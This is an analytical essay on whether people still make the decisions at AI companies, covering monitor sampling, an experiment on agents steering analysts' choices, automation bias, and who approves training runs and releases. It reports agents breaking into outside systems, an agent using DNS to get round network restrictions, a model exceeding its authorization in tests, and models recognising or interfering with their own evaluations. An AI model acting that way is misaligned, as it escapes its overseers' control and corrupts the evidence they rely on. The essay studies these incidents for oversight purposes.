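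Testing the filter on cases where staff already know the answer is better than reading a few flags at random. Random reading would be a weak check because it could easily miss the filter's errors, just as a random sample could easily miss the grader's errors on vaccines. Pistillo and colleagues report that outsiders have tested the AI monitors on cases with known answers, but know of no published equivalent for the people who read what the monitors pass on. Anthropic says it "did not run extensive evaluations" of the summaries or the human review. OpenAI lists reliability standards for human reviewers as future work.

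Under this system, transcripts without a flag get no dedicated human review. At Anthropic, the monitor passes between 500 and 1,000 transcripts for every one it flags. If it wrongly passed one transcript in a million, it would miss between 50 and 100 problems a week, which is as many cases as people read in that time.

Ordinary staff provide some protection, since they see their own agents' work and can report anything strange. OpenAI says its monitor flagged every interaction that employees reported separately, and found others that they hadn't reported. This is encouraging, but it compares the monitor only with problems that people noticed, so it can't show how many problems both missed.

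### Managers have always sampled

Heads of large organisations have never read everything their staff produced. A newspaper editor reads a few of the day's articles closely, and an auditor checks a sample of invoices. A defender of the AI companies could fairly ask why they should have to review everything their agents produce.

Reviewing a tiny percentage of the work is less of a problem than it sounds. The value of a random sample depends on how many items people read and hardly at all on what share of the total they read, so staff can learn as much about 100 million transcripts as about 100,000 by reading 50. If one transcript in ten had some fault, a random 50 would include at least one faulty transcript more than 99% of the time. Agents may even be easier to sample than people, because thousands of them run on the same model and a fault in one is probably a fault in many, whereas an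 auditor who catches one careless clerk learns little about the next. Reading 50 transcripts a week could be enough to find out how agents usually behave, but it is a poor way to find something that happens once in a thousand cases and does great damage.

The editor also relies on other people to check articles before they reach her. A reporter has checked the facts, a section editor has questioned the piece, and perhaps a lawyer has read it. She can safely read only a few articles because several people have already read the others. When separate agents write code, review it and summarise it for a manager, the manager may be the first person to look at the work, so a quick look that was enough when colleagues had already read the code may no longer be enough.

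The editor knows to read the story about the minister's finances because she learned from years of writing such stories that a mistake there could ruin the paper. Code reviewers learn in much the same way. At Anthropic, the junior share of technical hires has fallen from 27% to 9%, according to Financial Express, partly because Claude does work beginners used to do. The company now looks for autonomy and judgement in technical hires, and it can hire people who learned these elsewhere. But if other companies also stop training beginners, fewer people will eventually be able to tell when an agent's work is wrong.

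The best argument that people remain in charge is that they can direct the AI systems' work without reading all of it. A research leader could go a year without opening a transcript and still make her own decisions, as long as she carefully read the few results they depended on. Even if she read 50 transcripts a week, she could miss the one failed experiment that would have changed her mind about next year's main project.

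## How AI advice shapes the choices people make

A research leader who can't read most of her agents' work has to rely on their reports, which often include a recommendation she is free to reject. In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, published in October 2026, Amaç Herdağdelen, Hailey Joren and Alex Tamkin of Anthropic measured how much such recommendations sway experts.

### Fifty analysts and a coin

The experiment involved 61 analysts with experience in causal inference, the statistical study of cause and effect. According to Mediafax's *Agenții AI pot influența judecata experților*, a Romanian news report, the analysts had to recommend whether a fictional farmers' cooperative should expand or end a farm advice programme. Fifty worked with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, and the other 11 chose to work without an agent.

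Each analyst had to make four choices about method, each between two reasonable options. One was whether to measure a farm's productivity by harvest per hectare or by harvest per unit of cost, according to The Insider's *Аналитики в 86% случаев принимали решение, к которому их подталкивал ИИ-агент*. They also had to choose how to compare results, whether to count every farm in the cooperative or only those in the programme, and how to weight the data.

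The researchers secretly chose by coin toss which option the agent would favour. The agent had to argue for that option without distorting the data or misleading the analyst, and to give up its position if the evidence went against it. Analysts chose the agent's option in 86% of decisions.

Analysts would have agreed with an agent that had no influence about 50% of the time, because a coin toss decided which measure it favoured. If 80% of analysts would choose harvest per hectare whatever the agent said, 80% would agree with it when it favoured that measure and 20% when it favoured the other, for an average of 50%. Any other split gives the same average. For agreement to reach 86%, the agent's preference would have to determine about 72% of the decisions, with analysts making the other 28% on their own and agreeing with it on half of those.

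The influence was strong on all four choices. Obozrevatel's *ИИ незаметно манипулирует нашими решениями* reports rates ranging from 81% for the choice of which farms to count to 92% for the choice of productivity measure.

Among analysts who had stated a preference before the agent made its case, 60% changed their minds when it disagreed with them, compared with 6% when it agreed. If the agent disagreed with half of this group, a little over three-quarters of the group ended up with its option, so the analysts who hadn't stated a preference must have followed it more than 86% of the time. Forming a view first may therefore give people some protection from the agent's influence, though those who state a view early may simply hold it more firmly.

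When analysts explained their choices afterwards, 77% used the agent's arguments at least once, sometimes almost word for word, but only 15% said where the arguments came from. In a final questionnaire, 52% thought the recommendation reflected their own judgement more than the agent's. According to Obozrevatel, the agent had swayed these people about as much as it had swayed those who thought it had taken the lead. Analysts' impressions were therefore a poor guide to how much the agent had influenced them.

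The 11 analysts who worked without an agent aren't a proper control group, because they chose to work that way and had less experience on average. Six of them made serious errors of method, compared with three of the 50 who used the agent, and their median time was 90 minutes, compared with 65. The agent may well have helped, but the experiment can't show how much. The experiment provides much better evidence about the effect of the agent's preference, which was set by a coin flip.

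### From farm statistics to an AI company

People at a provider constantly make choices like these four. If a researcher wants to know whether textbooks make a model better at maths, somebody has to pick the maths tests, and several sets would be defensible. An agent that favoured one set could easily determine which one gets picked.

The experiment also differed from work at a provider in other ways. It covered a single invented task, and Herdağdelen and colleagues strengthened the agents' preferences to measure their effect. They think the influence could be weaker in everyday work, depending on the expert's views, how clear the task is and how the model behaves. The analysts also spent only about an hour with the agent. Staff at a provider work with the same agents for months, so they may learn where an agent's advice tends to be bad or get used to accepting it.

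The agents had less influence on the final recommendation, and the evidence that they changed it is rather weak. When the agent favoured expanding the programme, 54% of analysts recommended this, compared with 36% when it favoured something else. With about 25 analysts on each side, the difference is four or five people. TecnoAndroid's *Studio Anthropic* reports the statistical tests on a broader measure, which included a third option of prolonging the programme. If the agent had no effect, a difference as large as the one found on this measure would arise about 4% of the time in the simplest analysis, and about 7% of the time in the main one, which allowed for differences between participants. Both tests counted only differences in the expected direction.

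This is a problem for Pistillo and colleagues, who cite the 86% when they argue that people who authorize training runs and releases may not be making the decision themselves. That figure is for choices of method. Recommending whether to expand or end a programme is much more like deciding on a release, and the agents influenced those recommendations much less.

Herdağdelen and colleagues attribute this partly to a threshold, because analysts could compare their final result with the required productivity gain of 3–4%. But a threshold only helps if the result is sound, and the result depends on the earlier choices. If the programme raised the harvest per hectare by 6% but the harvest per unit of cost by only 2%, the choice of measure would determine whether it passed. An AI company's threshold for dangerous capabilities has the same weakness if an agent has helped to choose the tests.

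The researchers warn that agents' preferences, which nobody chose, could affect policy and research. UA.News' *Analysts chose AI's position in 86% of cases* adds that the researchers are particularly concerned about AI safety. In the experiment, the coin at least pushed different analysts toward different choices. If a hundred research teams used agents that all preferred the same measure, about 86 might choose it, and outsiders could easily mistake their agreement for independent confirmation.

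### When accepting a proposal is reasonable

Aghion and Tirole base their defence of rubber-stamping on a model in which a superior, called the principal, and a human subordinate, called the agent, have to choose a project. At first, neither knows which projects are good.

The principal puts some effort into finding out. She learns everything about the projects with probability E and otherwise learns nothing. The agent does the same and succeeds with probability e. If the principal knows the projects, she picks the one she wants. If only the agent knows them, he proposes the one he wants and she accepts it rather than choose blindly. If neither knows anything, no project goes ahead. So the agent makes the decision with probability

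(1 − E) × e

Suppose the subordinate is an AI agent that understands the options 90% of the time, so e = 0.9. A research leader with time to study most proposals might have E = 0.8, in which case the agent decides with probability 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18. If the number of proposals grows until she understands only a tenth of them, E falls to 0.1 and the agent decides with probability 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, even though her formal authority hasn't changed.

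How much she loses by this depends on how closely the agent's preferences match hers. Aghion and Tirole call this match congruence and write it as α. In the simplest version of their model, only two projects are worth considering, the principal gains from just one of them, and α is the probability that the agent prefers the same one. The chance that she gets the project she would have chosen with full knowledge is E + (1 − E)eα. The table gives this chance for e = 0.9.

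| Congruence | She understands 80% of proposals | She understands 10% of proposals |
|---|---|---|
| α = 0.9 | 96% | 83% |
| α = 0.3 | 85% | 34% |

A leader who is less attentive loses fairly little if her agent usually wants what she wants, and she may have better uses for the time she saves. But she loses most of her influence over the outcome if the agent usually wants something else.

She also has less reason to check a congruent agent. In the model, the value to her of understanding a proposal is proportional to 1 − αe, which is 0.19 when α is 0.9 and 0.73 when α is 0.3. But she has to act on her own estimate of α. If she thinks it is 0.9 when it is really 0.3, she will check very little, and she will get the project she wanted about a third of the time while expecting to get it five times out of six.

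Someone who estimates congruence from how often the agent has agreed with her can be misled, because it may have agreed for reasons she doesn't share. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) describes three AI advisers built from each participant's values. One matched both the decision those values favoured and the reasons for it, one matched only the decision, and one matched only the reasons. Participants saw the advisers respond to eight everyday dilemmas, then chose which, if any, to consult on new tasks, to let draft a message, or to let act for them. An adviser that matches only the decisions gives the favoured answer to every old dilemma but could go wrong on the next one. A research leader whose agent has recommended cheap experiments all year may think it shares her interest in testing ideas quickly, and find out that it doesn't when the best experiment is expensive.

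Pistillo and colleagues cite Aghion and Tirole for a general rule that people tend to approve what their agents propose. Aghion and Tirole's model supports this only when people know too little to choose for themselves. In a variation on the model, even an uninformed person can refuse to approve anything until the agent gives her verifiable evidence that rules out the project that would harm her. A leader at an AI company could do much the same by demanding the raw results of one decisive experiment, even if she had no time to study the whole proposal.

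AI agents fit the model imperfectly. In Aghion and Tirole's account, a human subordinate puts more effort into finding good projects when his boss is less likely to overrule him, which is one of the main benefits of leaving him alone. An AI agent presumably works just as hard either way, so the benefit may disappear. The model also assumes that the principal's information is true and complete. The analysts in the farm experiment studied the data with the help of an agent that was arguing for one side. A leader who learns about projects mostly from an agent's summaries may believe she understands 80% of the proposals when she understands only what the agent included.

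### What automated aids do to experts

*Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) reviewed decades of work on people who used automated aids, such as pilots with warning systems. It found automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on such an aid, in experts as well as beginners. People with this bias follow the aid's wrong advice, or miss a problem because the aid raised no alarm. The review concluded that training and instructions don't prevent it. Complacency, in which people stop checking the aid properly, occurred mainly where several tasks competed for a person's attention. Someone with dozens of AI research agents waiting for her approval is in that situation all day.

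An aid can make even very good experts worse. The Transmitter, a neuroscience news site, describes a study of 50 professionals who read mammograms with and without software that detects possible cancers. The six most skilled readers became significantly worse at detecting difficult cancers when they used the software. They may have looked less carefully at areas where it had found nothing. Six people is a small group, but a hospital would most want to rely on its most skilled readers when the software fails.

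The Transmitter also describes an experiment, closely resembling Anthropic's, in which researchers gave estate agents listings with manipulated prices. The agents averaged seven to nine years of experience, yet the listed price influenced their valuations as strongly as it did those of undergraduates. The students admitted the influence, while the agents mostly denied it and said they had relied on the features of the house, the neighbourhood and their professional judgement. No AI was involved, so experts' trouble noticing outside influence seems quite general.

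Some of the deference in these studies might be harmless if the advice were usually good, but Walter Quattrociocchi, Chiara Marcoccia and Valerio Capraro tested advice that was deliberately wrong. In their five experiments with 3,132 participants, summarised by TecnoAndroid, people answered hard questions and could always say they didn't know. When they saw the AI's wrong suggestion, they became much less willing to say they didn't know. Their accuracy fell to about a third of its level without AI, while their confidence nearly doubled. Paying them for right answers and penalising wrong ones reduced the effect only slightly. The questions were designed to be hard for these participants, so experts working in their own field might do better.

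Experts seem to add something when they work with AI on a task they know. *AI-Assisted Teams Outperform AI-Led Teams but Not Human-Only Teams* (2026) reports a trial in which 288 researchers, in 103 randomly assigned teams, checked whether social science results could be reproduced. Some teams worked without AI, some used ChatGPT as a tool, and some were led by ChatGPT. The teams that used it as a tool did better than the teams it led, but no better than the teams without it. Models have improved since the trial, so AI-led teams might now do much better. If they did, people would have a good reason to defer to AI more, and would find it harder to notice when they shouldn't.

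Governments have often responded to these worries by requiring a person to approve an algorithm's recommendations. Ben Green examined 41 such policies in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He argues that people can't do what the policies ask of them, because the evidence shows that they are bad at spotting an algorithm's errors. He also argues that the policies make it easier to adopt faulty algorithms, since everyone can point to the person who is supposed to catch the mistakes. That person may then take the blame for a decision they had little chance of improving. Green proposes instead that an agency justify an algorithm before using it, with evidence that any human oversight works, and then submit that justification to public review.

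Green wrote about governments, and senior staff at an AI company usually know far more about the systems they oversee than government officials know about theirs. A person who catches only some errors is also better than nobody, as long as the company doesn't relax its other checks because she is there. But his main demand applies well to AI companies. If a company says a person approves every important decision, it should be able to show that this person sometimes catches a bad one.

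### Different reasons for agreeing

If an agent proposes using next month's computing power on a new way of filtering training data and a research leader approves, the company's records will contain the same approval however she reached her decision. She may have read the results, considered two alternatives and concluded that the agent was right. She may have had twenty other proposals to review that afternoon and approved this one because nothing looked wrong. Or she may have read the proposal carefully without realising that the agent had argued for one option and barely mentioned the others.

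A leader who accepts an AI agent's good advice after thinking it over needs no help. If she deferred to the agent because she lacked time, she needs fewer proposals to review or more colleagues to share the work. If the agent steered her, extra time may not help much, because she could spend it all considering the same one-sided case. It would help more to have a colleague, or an agent built on a different model, argue for the alternatives.

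The farm experiment looks mostly like steering. The analysts had no other decisions waiting, and they took in the agent's arguments well enough to repeat them. TecnoAndroid objects that someone who follows a convincing argument for a sound method hasn't necessarily given up their intellectual independence. This is fair to the analysts, since both options were defensible and the experiment provides no evidence that they would have accepted a bad one. But their choices depended heavily on a coin toss. Many of a provider's choices are also between defensible options, such as whether a model should raise ethical questions about a tobacco company's business plan. An agent's preference could settle a question like that without anybody making a mistake.

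Steering of this kind is much milder than severe disempowerment, in which an AI shapes a person's beliefs, values or actions so extensively that it fundamentally compromises their judgement. Anthropic studied 1.5 million Claude.ai conversations and found the potential for severe disempowerment in roughly one in 1,000 to one in 10,000. That rate is fairly reassuring about extreme cases, but it probably would not have included the farm analysts. They could still reason perfectly well, and the agent influenced them on questions where good reasoning allowed either answer.

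People may also agree with AI agents more often because the agents have improved. Suppose a researcher answers yes-or-no questions on her own and is right 90% of the time. If an adviser is right 70% of the time, and their mistakes are unrelated, the two will agree on 66% of questions. If the adviser improves until it is right 95% of the time, they will agree on 86%, the same rate as in the farm experiment, even though she ignores the adviser.

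Staff may often agree with an AI because its advice is accurate, so a high rate of agreement in a company's records is very little evidence that they have stopped deciding. That explanation doesn't work for the farm experiment, where a coin flip determined what the agent would recommend. It is also less convincing for questions of value, because an adviser can't become more accurate about a matter on which reasonable people differ.

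Other evidence could help distinguish these cases. If staff recorded their own view before they saw the agent's, a company could check whether they changed their minds more often when the agent had good reasons than when it had poor ones, as people who think about advice should. It could also compare approvals on busy and quiet days for proposals of similar quality, to find out whether lack of time is the problem. Steering is harder to detect, because people who have been steered may have good reasons for what they chose. The best test is probably to vary at random which of two reasonable options the agent recommends, as Herdağdelen and colleagues did. Pistillo and colleagues would instead plant flawed proposals and count how many of them people reject, but a leader could reject every flawed proposal and still let an agent make all her choices between good ones.

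It would also help to know whether people defer to an argument or to its source. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) gave education experts identical pieces of student work with a deliberately wrong score, which the experts could correct. They told some experts that a person had given the score and others that an AI had. Since the work and the score were the same, a difference in the corrections would have to come from the label. An AI company could do the same with research proposals by telling half of its reviewers that a colleague had written them.

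A research leader could collect some of this evidence about herself by writing down what she would choose before she opened the agent's recommendation. After a few months she would know how often the recommendations changed her mind, and could check whether the changes had been good. But she could do this only for choices she knew were hers to make. If an agent had picked the measure of success before it wrote the report, she would have no reason to write down which measure she would have chosen.

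## Who approves training runs and releases

After a research project produces something worth building on, someone has to decide whether to train a new model at full scale and, later, whether to release it. AI companies' written rules assign many of these decisions to a few senior people, so it is fairly easy to find out who has formal authority. Whether they also have real authority depends largely on what they read before they approve, and models now produce a good deal of that material.

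### Two signatures at Anthropic

The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect on 8 July gives most of the authority to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy. Staff with the relevant expertise assess the risks of the company's models and draft a Risk Report, which colleagues criticise. The chief executive and the officer then decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether development and deployment can go ahead. They inform the board of directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of independent trustees, afterwards.

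Some decisions involve more people:

| Decision | Who approves it | Role of the others |
|---|---|---|
| An ordinary Risk Report and the plans that depend on it | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Board and trust hear afterwards |
| A Risk Report that relies heavily on comparison with competitors | Board and trust, as well as the two executives | None |
| The choice of outside reviewers | Trust | Company selects them and consults the board |
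| A change to the policy | Board | The two executives propose it, and the board consults the trust |

The rule about competitors applies when Anthropic argues that its model adds little danger because other companies' models are dangerous anyway. Anthropic could defend almost any release this way, so it makes sense to require more people to agree.

Anthropic publishes Risk Reports only every three to six months and makes many decisions between them. The Responsible Scaling Officer approves "relevant" development and deployment decisions and also makes the judgement calls about what the policy means. If Anthropic determines that a model it uses internally poses much greater risks than earlier ones, it has 30 days to publish an analysis, and agents running on that model could do research throughout that time.

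According to ETV Bharat, the chief executive is Dario Amodei and the Responsible Scaling Officer is Sam McCandlish. Both are co-founders, and Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* lists their holdings at about 245 million and 243 million shares. The policy bars outside reviewers from having any financial interest in the company, but the two people whose approval matters most have a very large one. Executives at most companies own shares, and Anthropic's founders have pledged to give away 80% of theirs, but it would still be useful for someone without shares to be able to stop a release.

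The trust comes closest to this. It elects and removes a majority of the board, though it doesn't manage daily operations. Since April 2026 it has also been able to demand an outside review of a Risk Report, according to Anthropic's (2026) record of changes to the policy. This may be the trust's most useful power over particular decisions, because the trustees otherwise learn about the risks mainly from the people they are meant to check. The board also has a safety and risk committee. Its members, according to The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?*, are the chief executive of the drug company Novartis and a former Trump White House official.

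Anthropic's seven founders jointly control 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters. Each founder has one vote on how to use that block, so any four of them can decide. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thezvi concludes from the company's prospectus that the founders and employees together could overrule the trust. Ordinary staff also have some influence, since at least 200 of them receive the final Risk Report without redactions and any of them can report a breach of the policy anonymously.

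### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, but the chief executive, or a person he designates, makes the final decision on a release and accepts any remaining risk. The board's Safety and Security Committee oversees these decisions and can delay a release until the company has addressed its concerns.

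Google DeepMind relies more on committees. The September 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework defines "critical capability levels" at which a model could do severe harm without precautions. When a model reaches one of these levels, staff write a safety case, a structured argument that the precautions are good enough. A corporate governance body has to accept the safety case before the model's general release.

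A committee makes it harder for one executive to push a release through. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's tracing condition, however, requires someone who both understood the model and accepted responsibility for it. A committee can make that person harder to find, while an executive who signs alone at least knows that people will blame her if the release goes wrong.

### What Delaware law requires

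Anthropic is a public benefit corporation under Delaware law, as is OpenAI's operating company. Their directors must therefore balance investors' interests against a wider public benefit. Section 141(b) of Delaware's corporation law requires every director to be a natural person, meaning a human being, so a Delaware corporation can't put an AI system on its board.

Section 141(e) nevertheless protects directors who rely in good faith on the company's records or on reports from its officers, employees and board committees. It also protects a director who relies in good faith on outside experts, if the company chose them with reasonable care and the director reasonably believes the matter is within their competence. Directors could hardly run a large company otherwise, since they cannot personally audit the accounts or test the products.

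The protection in section 141(e) has limits. In 1980 the directors of Trans Union, a company that leased railway wagons, approved its sale after a meeting of about two hours. They had no written report on the price and relied mainly on a 20-minute talk by the chief executive. In *Smith v. Van Gorkom* (1985), the Delaware Supreme Court found them grossly negligent and refused to apply the section, which it said allowed "good faith, not blind, reliance". Delaware has since let companies shield directors from paying damages for carelessness.

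If McCandlish gave Anthropic's board a risk assessment that Claude had largely written, the directors could probably rely on it, because it would come from an officer or employee. It is less clear whether they could rely on an answer they got directly from Claude, because the law refers to experts as persons and a court would have to decide whether the answer counted as one of the company's records. Directors who wanted to be safe could have an employee put the answer in a report.

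Delaware law gives people formal authority over a company by requiring its directors to be natural persons, but it does very little to ensure that people produced or checked the information those directors use. The requirement also doesn't cover executives, who make most of the decisions about training and release.

### The pauses of 2026

People at OpenAI and Anthropic stopped work or refused to approve it several times in the second half of 2026, which is good evidence that their authority is more than a formality.

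In July, OpenAI was testing how well its agents could hack, and about 700 of them broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI found out on 20 July that its agents were probably responsible. It announced a two-week training pause on 18 August and kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August. It based the decision on records of what the agents had done and on its view that its controls needed strengthening. The pause doesn't seem to have hurt the company much, since it began to release GPT-6 Astra, its new flagship model, on 3 September.

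The second pause was broader. On 20 September an agent in a training run used DNS, the system that looks up internet addresses, to get round its network restrictions and send questions to an outside chatbot. OpenAI's monitor flagged the incident within 15 minutes. By 25 September OpenAI had said it would pause all other training, evaluation and use of tools for its most capable models, and resume training only when it was confident in additional safeguards. The Associated Press instead linked the pause to agents that had probed US government websites over the summer, so the DNS incident may not have been the only trigger. This pause was potentially much more disruptive than the one in August because OpenAI set no end date.

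A few days later, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within what it was authorized to do. Of the four cases, this looks most like the decision a release procedure is supposed to produce, because the company gave up the launch of a nearly finished product after seeing bad test results.

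At the end of July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three real organisations during badly configured cybersecurity tests. On 31 August it said it had halted external cyber evaluations and, for several weeks, paused its higher-risk training environments, simulated settings where a model practises tasks. Halting evaluations may leave less evidence for the next release decision.

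The public accounts mostly describe these as decisions by a company. The rules suggest that senior executives made them, but don't show whether a chief executive decided herself or accepted her security team's recommendation. Either way, people gave up training time or a product launch while competitors kept working.

Most of these decisions followed an agent doing something plainly forbidden, and an executive doesn't need to know much about machine learning to worry about a break-in. Refusing a release is harder when the report looks good but one of the tests behind it is faulty. This happened with the flattering version of GPT-4o, which OpenAI approved for launch.

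Evidence from AI systems can also strengthen human control. In the DNS incident, a monitor detected the agent's behaviour long before a person would have found it, which allowed people to respond. An executive with a good monitor can stop things she would otherwise never hear about. She still depends on the monitor, though, because she can't make decisions about behaviour it misses.

### Tests that models write and grade

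Much of the evidence for a release comes from tests of what a model can do and how it behaves. Pistillo and colleagues present evidence that AI agents help with these tests. Some of it comes from the companies' own system cards, including those for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview.

Petri, a testing tool that Anthropic has published, uses AI models to test another model. A researcher writes a short description of a situation, for example that the model being tested discovers fraud while working as an accountant's assistant. An "auditor" model then plays the accountant, invents the emails and files, and decides when to end the conversation. A "judge" model reads the transcript and scores it for deception and other faults. Staff read some of the transcripts and look at the average scores. An executive may see a result only as a single sentence in a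 long report.

People choose the situations and write the scoring instructions, so they still direct the test in an important way. But models determine what the accountant says, whether the situation is believable and whether a half-true answer counts as deception. Models have less influence over tests with an answer key, such as a set of chemistry questions, although somebody still has to check the key.

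In the system card for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic disclosed that staff under time pressure had used the model to debug the software evaluating it and to analyse the results. The company acknowledged that a misaligned model could interfere with its own tests in this way, but did not think the risk was significant for Opus 4.6, and it may well have been right. The arrangement would be harder to defend for a more capable model, and the time pressure is unlikely to go away.

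A large number of tests may reassure executives too much. If five tests for a dangerous ability each miss it 20% of the time, and they fail independently, all five will miss it only about once in 3,000 cases (0.2⁵). But the tests may share a blind spot, for example because the same model wrote and graded them all. If that blind spot causes half of each test's misses, all five will miss the ability about 10% of the time, roughly 300 times as often. The executive will see the same five good results in both cases.

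Pistillo and colleagues report that models are increasingly able to recognise a test and change their behaviour, so a model could also do well on all five tests because it recognised them and behaved differently, whoever wrote them.

Anthropic writes in its Responsible Scaling Policy that AI systems might eventually do much of the research behind risk assessments. It recommends that developers then examine the possibility that "much of the key evidence is suspect" because AI systems have manipulated it. This is one of its industry-wide recommendations, which the company says it can't commit to following alone.

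Executives should have at least some evidence from a separate source, such as a grader built on another company's model or an outside organisation. This matters more than having people write and grade every test, which would limit staff to far fewer tests and still leave the blind spots that human testers share. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) is an example of useful disagreement from outside a company. It agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed one of the company's warning thresholds.

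Outside evaluators still depend on the company for access. According to Pistillo and colleagues, METR had planned to check how much computing power Anthropic devoted to safety, but this check was dropped partway through the assessment.

### The threshold for dramatic acceleration

The threshold METR had in mind concerns AI's contribution to AI research. Under Anthropic's policy, the company reaches it if its models become able to replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The company also reaches it if progress doubles in speed, compared both with the rate Anthropic would expect if AI contributed little and with the fastest sustained rate it has seen under those conditions. For this second route, it must also be plausible that automated research accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, and further acceleration must seem likely.

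Doubling here means making two years' progress in one. In Anthropic's example, computing power and training efficiency each triple in a normal year, so the effective scale of training grows ninefold. A company that had doubled its speed would multiply that scale by 81 in a year.

It was a very close call whether Anthropic had crossed this threshold in the summer. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 times from the figures in the private version of the August risk report. Most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking the company had not crossed the threshold by mid-July. By November, Ajeya Cotra of METR thought Anthropic appeared to have crossed it, according to a comment quoted by thezvi.

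Anthropic changed its position within about two weeks, in successive versions of its S-1, the prospectus that an American company files before selling shares to the public. On 26 October it warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards. On 2 November it added that this had already happened, and that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November it said it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress. The day before, it had said in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 that it didn't think that model met the threshold, though it was uncertain.

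Zinner argues that the two statements are compatible, because one is about a single model and the other is about where the company's research is going. He also defends using forecasts, on the grounds that benchmark scores show how well past research went, so a company that waited for them would make its safety decisions too late. This seems right, but it means that the decision depends heavily on the judgement of a few people, and outsiders can't check it. Anthropic's redactions kept forecasts for future models out of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

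The distinction between a model and a trend could affect whether Anthropic must get an outside review. The company must get one when a heavily redacted Risk Report covers a "highly capable" model, which it defines as one that crosses this threshold. If the company has met the threshold but no current model has, it could argue that the duty doesn't apply yet. McCandlish would largely make that decision, because he interprets the policy as Responsible Scaling Officer. He has promised a report on where the company stands relative to the threshold.

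Anthropic's plans for this stage include an "eyes on everything" state, in which it would log all critical work on AI development and use AI to search the logs for security threats, suspicious behaviour by people or AI systems, and training that conflicts with Claude's constitution. It is hard to see how people could check that much work by themselves, but using AI would also make the two executives more dependent on AI systems for information about their own company. Anthropic warns in the prospectus that it may lose sight of some processes, to the point where they become difficult for any group of people "to understand and control".

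### Decisions reserved for people

In the 2 November version, Anthropic also said it was considering requiring "human review and approval of certain decisions" as AI agents take on more of its research. Pistillo and colleagues, who quote the statement, point out that the company has not specified which decisions.

A prospectus is meant to warn investors about risks, and "considering" a requirement does not commit the company to adopting it. The statement is useful mainly for what it implies about existing practice. Under Anthropic's policy, two people already decide on the adequacy of a Risk Report and on the plans that depend on it. A new requirement would therefore probably cover lower-level decisions, such as starting a large experiment or relaxing the monitoring of an agent. If the company is only now considering human approval for these, some of them may not require it today.

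Existing lists of research tasks don't settle which decisions to reserve for humans. Epoch AI's list includes whether to commit large amounts of computing power to a project and what to add to the main model, but not whether to loosen the monitoring of agents. Pistillo and colleagues want companies to publish their own lists. Outsiders can't complain that a company has handed over a reserved decision if they don't know which decisions it has reserved.

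The current rules also assume that people hold certain jobs. OpenAI's framework gives the chief executive the final decision on releases, and Sam Altman, who has that job, has talked about an AI system doing it. He told Tyler Cowen in late 2025 that it would be to his shame if OpenAI were not the first large company with an AI chief executive. He described the idea as a thought experiment that helped him plan the organisation, in which he asked what would have to happen before an AI system could run it better than he does. He also expected people to keep trusting other people more than AI for some time, perhaps irrationally.

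His remark was a thought experiment, not a plan to let an AI system approve releases. In September 2026 he also warned the United Nations Security Council that AI might advance too quickly for people to keep track of it or step in. Still, the thought experiment exposes a gap in the rules, because Delaware requires directors to be human but not chief executives. If OpenAI appointed an AI system as chief executive and left its framework unchanged, the system would decide on releases, and the human board could only oversee it. A company that wants a person to make the decision should say so in the rule instead of relying on the job title.

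### Commercial pressure

Competition gives executives a strong reason to approve training runs and releases. According to thezvi's reading of Anthropic's prospectus, the company's core business plan is to have AI build better AI, and it claims it will lose to its rivals if that plan fails. He also concludes that, apart from admitting outside evaluators, Anthropic won't slow down unless the rest of the industry does.

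Anthropic's policy makes a similar argument about safety. If one developer paused while others continued, those with the weakest precautions would set the pace. Anthropic therefore promises to delay development only if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a comparable model. The delay would last until Anthropic had a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained. It says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases too. The promise is weakest when rivals are close, which is when an executive is likely to feel the most pressure to release.

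An executive who approves a risky model because a rival is about to release a worse one has still made a decision. She has weighed a reason, perhaps a bad one, and people can argue with her about it. A decision can be under human control even if it is hard and she dislikes the options. That control would disappear only if no test result could persuade her to refuse, because then she would have no real chance to choose otherwise.

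The 2026 pauses suggest that the companies have not reached that point. Anthropic's structure also gives its founders some protection from investors who want faster releases, but not from competitors or their own wish to win. The company tells investors that this structure may lead to decisions that conflict with their financial interests, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'*.

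Commercial pressure probably reduces human involvement in these decisions more while staff are gathering the evidence than when an executive makes the decision. When a release date is close, people who would have checked a test by hand ask a model to do it, as they did with Opus 4.6. The executive may take as long over her decision as before, but the report she reads contains less human judgement. Correcting this would take fairly few resources. OpenAI gave up two weeks of training in August, and a company that can do that can also spare staff to design and grade by hand the few tests that would change its mind about a release.

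## How to measure whether people still decide

If AI companies designed and graded their most important tests by hand, more human judgement would go into their releases. Outsiders would still struggle to see this, because the companies mostly publish figures on how much work AI does, such as Claude's share of Anthropic's code. Pistillo and colleagues report a similar figure from OpenAI, whose research organisation was using 5.7 workdays of agent effort for every human workday in November 2026.

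These figures measure output, and a decision may produce very little of it. OpenAI's 10,000 agents generated about 130 billion tokens of text in their 88 hours on the Navier–Stokes problem, which would take one person roughly 3,500 to 4,500 years to read full-time. If ten people had supervised the agents throughout, people would have put in about 0.1% of the hours. That share would be the same whether one of them had picked the problem after weeks of thought or an agent had suggested it and an executive had agreed within a minute.

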